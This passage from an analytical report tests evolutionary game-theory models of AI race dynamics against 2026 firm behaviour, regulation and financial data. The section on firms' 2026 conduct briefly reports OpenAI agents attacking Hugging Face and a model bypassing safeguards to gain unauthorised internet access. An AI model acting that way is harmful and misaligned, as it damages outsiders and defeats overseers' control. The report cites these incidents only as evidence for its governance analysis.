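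The research on both people and language models also needs independent replication. Han co-authored the human experiment, all the language-model studies described here, and the standard race model. *Humans Are More Diverse* reproduced the human experiment's main regression almost exactly, but it used the same data and involved both of the experiment's authors.

### Experts playing out an AI race

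Simulation games let people do more than choose between two options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game for exploring how AI might develop. Players in a game like this can negotiate, form alliances and invent options that a payoff table leaves out, so such games can reveal strategies that modellers have missed.

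Such games are weaker tests. Their designers decide how quickly AI advances and how bad a disaster is, just as a modeller chooses payoffs, and players who race may be responding to those decisions. The setting may also influence players. About half of the games were for paying clients, and the British charity that now owns Intelligence Rising works partly to raise awareness of the risks of AI. To find out whether competition makes players careless, the organisers would have to run the same scenario with and without a rival, assign players at random and record how much safety work each group gave up.

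## Can the models be checked against real firms and regulators?

Laboratory players, language models and role-players all stand in for the companies and agencies that the models describe. Checking a model against the real ones is harder, partly because modellers use the word "validation" for four different things:

- running a simulation to see whether it agrees with the equations
- choosing parameter values that look plausible
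- reproducing a pattern that somebody has already observed
- predicting something that nobody has yet seen

A simulation shows what a model's assumptions imply, but it doesn't compare the model with the real world. Plausible parameters make the assumptions more realistic, but they don't show that the conclusions are right. A modeller can keep adjusting a model until it reproduces a known pattern, so a correct prediction is the strongest of these four kinds of evidence. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

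### What AI governance models have done so far

Most of the evolutionary models described above go no further than simulation. Li and colleagues write that their simulations verified their theory of AI-generated misinformation, but they simulated the same equations that they had already solved. They also describe one run incorrectly, reporting that firms turn truthful and users leave. With the listed parameter values, the equations instead lead firms to produce false content and users to adopt it, which is the outcome expected for that run.

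Bashir and colleagues say that their results "formally support" proposals for transparency, cheap monitoring and meaningful sanctions. The support is formal in that the proposals follow from the model's assumptions, which the paper doesn't test on real users.

None of these models uses payoffs estimated from company records. The usual values in the standard race model ($s = 1.5$, $b = 4$, $c = 1$) are illustrative. Fernández Domingos and Han tried to reproduce an observed pattern and predict a new one, but they used laboratory participants, and their main prediction failed.

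In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues concede that there have been few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulation would do. In their research plan, they recommend using field data to calibrate models of mixed human and AI populations. For AI development and regulation, they list scenario analysis, experiments and simulations with language models, but no field data.

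### How researchers tested a model of vaccination

Researchers have gone further with vaccination. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, modelled two periods when vaccination fell in England and Wales: the scare over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s and the one over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in the 1990s. Parents in the model copy others who seem better off, with a probability proportional to the gain. If $x$ is the share who vaccinate and $L$ is the number of reported cases, then

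$$\dot{x} = \kappa x(1-x)(L - \omega),$$

where $\kappa$ is the speed of imitation and $\omega$ is the number of cases at which the vaccine and the disease seem equally risky. This is the replicator equation with a payoff difference that depends on the disease. A scare raises $\omega$, and vaccination then falls until an outbreak pushes $L$ above it.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya compared this model with three simpler ones, which left out imitation, the response to outbreaks, or both. They combined each of the four models with five curves for the rise and fall of fear, and scored all 20 combinations on how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. For both vaccines, the full model beat the simpler ones under four of the five curves. Under the fifth, in which fear rose gradually, levelled off and fell gradually, the model with neither imitation nor a response to outbreaks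 did better.

They then took an extended version that also modelled the spread of the disease, fitted it to the early years of the whooping cough scare, and compared its predictions with what happened later. When fitted to data up to 1977, it predicted badly. Once the data included the first large outbreak, in 1978, it predicted both vaccination and cases fairly well until 1988.

This is far better evidence than any AI race model has, though it has limits. Bauch and Bhattacharyya worked decades later, knowing how the scares had ended, and they supplied the shape of the fear curve themselves. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* notes that imitation models fit data on vaccine scares better than models of a homogeneous population, but that social influence may be unrelated to the risk of disease, as when parents vaccinate because everyone else does.

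The test was possible because vaccination rates summarise the same decision made by large numbers of parents every year. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for AI developers, and with only five leading firms, the share playing Safe could take only six values.

### What could measure each parameter?

The speed advantage is probably the easiest to estimate, since a firm can record how long a precaution delays it. For example, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November 2026 announcement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He said the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

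If the model would otherwise take six months to develop, skipping this precaution would make Anthropic 23% faster ($s = 1.23$). If it would take a year, skipping the precaution would make Anthropic 12% faster. The dilemma zone in a short race would then run from 0.19 to 0.73 or from 0.10 to 0.70, respectively, instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. A lower speed advantage therefore weakens the warning against regulating short races when the risk is low. But firms take many precautions, and a single delay understates their combined effect. The delay may also overstate the effect of this precaution because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, smaller-scale research continued and will recover part of the lost time.

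The setback probability is much harder to measure because it is the chance that a firm that skips every precaution loses everything. If ten model generations, each with the same independent risk, passed without such a loss, that record would rule out only probabilities above 26% at the 95% confidence level. The record would also come from firms that did take some precautions.

Incident reports are of limited help in checking the models. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the economic damage was minimal but that a more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. The victim was another company and OpenAI stayed in the race, so the incident is better evidence of harm to outsiders than of the kind of setback to the developer that the model describes.

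Estimating the detection probability requires an estimate of how many violations went undetected. Ecologists solve a similar problem with wild animals by comparing two independent searches. If outside evaluators found 20 violations, internal auditors found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. The evaluators would then have detected two-thirds of the violations and the auditors half. Obvious violations tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low and both detection rates too high. This method would require companies to give two separate teams access to their records, and no published data of this kind exist for AI developers.

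Investors' valuations offer a rough way to compare the prize with the revenue earned during the race. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before it sold shares to the public, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the valuation equals about 22 years of revenue. If the whole valuation were the prize, the race would have to last about 80 years to reach the late regime.

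But a valuation is a poor measure of the prize, because it includes the revenue that a firm expects even if it comes second. It can also change quickly, and this one had been about $2 trillion a week earlier. The prize in the model is the difference between winning and losing, so it would be better to measure how far one firm's value falls when a rival takes the lead. If the loser of a two-team race were still worth half as much as the winner, the slower team's share would be a third, and the dilemma zone would shrink to between 0.33 and 0.43.

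Company accounts should include the cost of precautions, but firms don't usually report it separately. The standard model sets it at half of a Safe team's revenue, which looks far too high. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. It therefore spent about $17 billion, including $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. All other spending came to slightly less than half of revenue, so precautions could reach the model's figure only if they also accounted for some of the spending on computing and infrastructure.

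Moving staff costs little by comparison. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Even at $5 million a year each, 100 people would cost less than 1% of annualized third-quarter revenue. Slower progress is a larger loss, but it should be counted only once, as part of the speed advantage.

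### When is a fine as bad as a lost round?

Even an accurate estimate of the detection probability is of little use if the model has the wrong penalty. In the standard model, a detected team loses the whole round's revenue, and a Safe rival collects it. By contrast, the EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

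The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Three per cent of a year's revenue is 11 days' revenue, so the largest possible fine matches the model's penalty of one round's revenue only if a round lasts 11 days. A race of 100 such rounds would take a plausible three years, but losing one round's revenue hardly matters in a race that short. The regulator would also have to bring a new case every 11 days.

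In a long race, where revenue does matter, a year is a more natural length for a round. The table compares Always Safe with Always Unsafe in such a race. It assumes that the regulator catches every violation and that a fifth of the market is in the EU.

| Penalty for playing Unsafe | Imitation favours Always Safe above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Fine of 3% of revenue | 0.63 |
| Fine of 20% of revenue | 0.55 |
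| Exclusion from the EU market | 0.41 |
| Loss of the whole round's revenue | Any risk |

Excluding a firm from a fifth of the market has a greater effect than a fine of the same size because a careful rival gains the customers, whereas a fine goes into public funds. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which resembles the consequence of detection in the standard model much more closely than a fine does. Predictions about monitoring in long races therefore apply to regulators who can block access to a market, but hardly at all to those who can only impose fines.

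### What firms did in 2026

The standard model predicts that in a short race in the dilemma zone, nearly every developer will play Unsafe and conditional caution will not survive. Four events in 2026 are relevant to this prediction, though each has more than one possible explanation.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This resembles a move from Always Safe towards Conditionally Safe, and it fits the prediction that a firm is at a disadvantage if it is careful alone. But the new condition depends on the firm's lead, and no strategy in the standard model does. The change also doesn't show that firms imitate each other, because a company could have made it by calculating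 its best reply. To support imitation, researchers would need evidence that Anthropic was copying a less cautious rival that was doing better.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), after the attack on Hugging Face it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, in September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

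OpenAI responded to its own accidents, whereas the standard strategies respond only to a rival's conduct or to nothing. The closest match is the reinforcement learner described earlier, which drops actions that turn out worse than expected. But fear of lawsuits or regulation would explain the pauses equally well, as would the need to fix a security hole before continuing. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, but outsiders can't easily check by how much.

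Also in September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's, which Amodei described as a unilateral commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). A Conditionally Safe developer would respond this way. An imitator might too, but imitators in the models copy what has earned more, and OpenAI made its pledge before the practice could have earned Anthropic much. Both companies were also reacting to the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gives as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

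Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a process closer to the one in the models. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would be payoff-driven imitation, with recruits as the payoff, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its value.

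The pretraining delay announced in November looks most like Always Safe. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and US companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could lose a firm its lead. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, might have led one to expect otherwise. thezvi read the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

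Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can verify the new one. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and the company announced it as a safety measure only after its shares began trading on 19 November. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. On this reading, the delay is partly publicity and costs the company little.

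UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but the index provider MSCI added the company to its indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The announcement may therefore not have caused the rise. UA.News also gives a financial explanation for the wider calls to slow down. Each new model costs more than the last, so spending less on the race makes it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable.

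OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out. The enforceable pledges described earlier serve the same purpose, but the pledge model leaves out a legal obstacle that real firms face. If competitors simply agreed to slow down, the authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

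These events count against the simplest version of the prediction, in which every leading firm always cuts corners. They don't refute the standard model, because a modeller can explain almost any conduct afterwards by choosing a setback probability below 0.78 if firms cut corners or above 0.78 if they slowed down. A firm also may not follow a single strategy. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices.

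### Tests that could fail

Anthropic's delay offers one test. Conditionally Safe rivals should slow down after it, and Always Unsafe rivals should carry on. In September, a shared reaction to the Hugging Face attack could explain why two companies acted together, but this time Anthropic says that there was no incident. If outside evaluators recorded the planned and actual start dates of each rival's next training run, researchers could see whether the rival had delayed it. A rival that started on time or early was not playing Conditionally Safe. The test is imperfect because rivals could have read about the delay in the October prospectus and changed their plans before anyone began keeping records.

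State AI laws could provide a larger test. Researchers could compare developers that a law covers with similar ones that it exempts, before and after it takes effect. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Many states have no comparable law, but comparing states directly would probably fail because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

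Suppose the share of developers publishing safety tests rises from 40% to 70% among those covered by a law, and from 35% to 45% among those exempt from it. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, it raised the share among covered developers by 20 percentage points. This alone wouldn't be evidence that firms imitate each other, since a firm that calculates its best option would also obey the law if the penalty were large enough.

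The exempt developers provide the sharper test of whether firms copy success. If they do, exempt firms should adopt the new practice where covered firms prosper and avoid it where covered firms lose customers. A firm that calculates its own best choice would change only if its own payoffs had changed. If exempt firms' choices were unrelated to how well covered firms were doing, that would count against the Fermi rule and every other rule based on copying success. But if exempt firms do copy covered ones, a simple comparison of the two groups understates the law's effect, so researchers would need to measure the copying as well.

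Modellers could also register forecasts before a rule takes effect. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor. A modeller could publish in advance the parameter values, the conduct to be measured, the date of measurement and a probability for each outcome. Someone using a best-reply model could do the same, and a third forecaster could predict no change.

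A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the evolutionary model gives an 80% chance that most covered firms will delay their next training run, it scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A model that averaged above 0.25 over a series of rules would have done worse than that forecaster, and choosing a different setback probability afterwards could not change its score.
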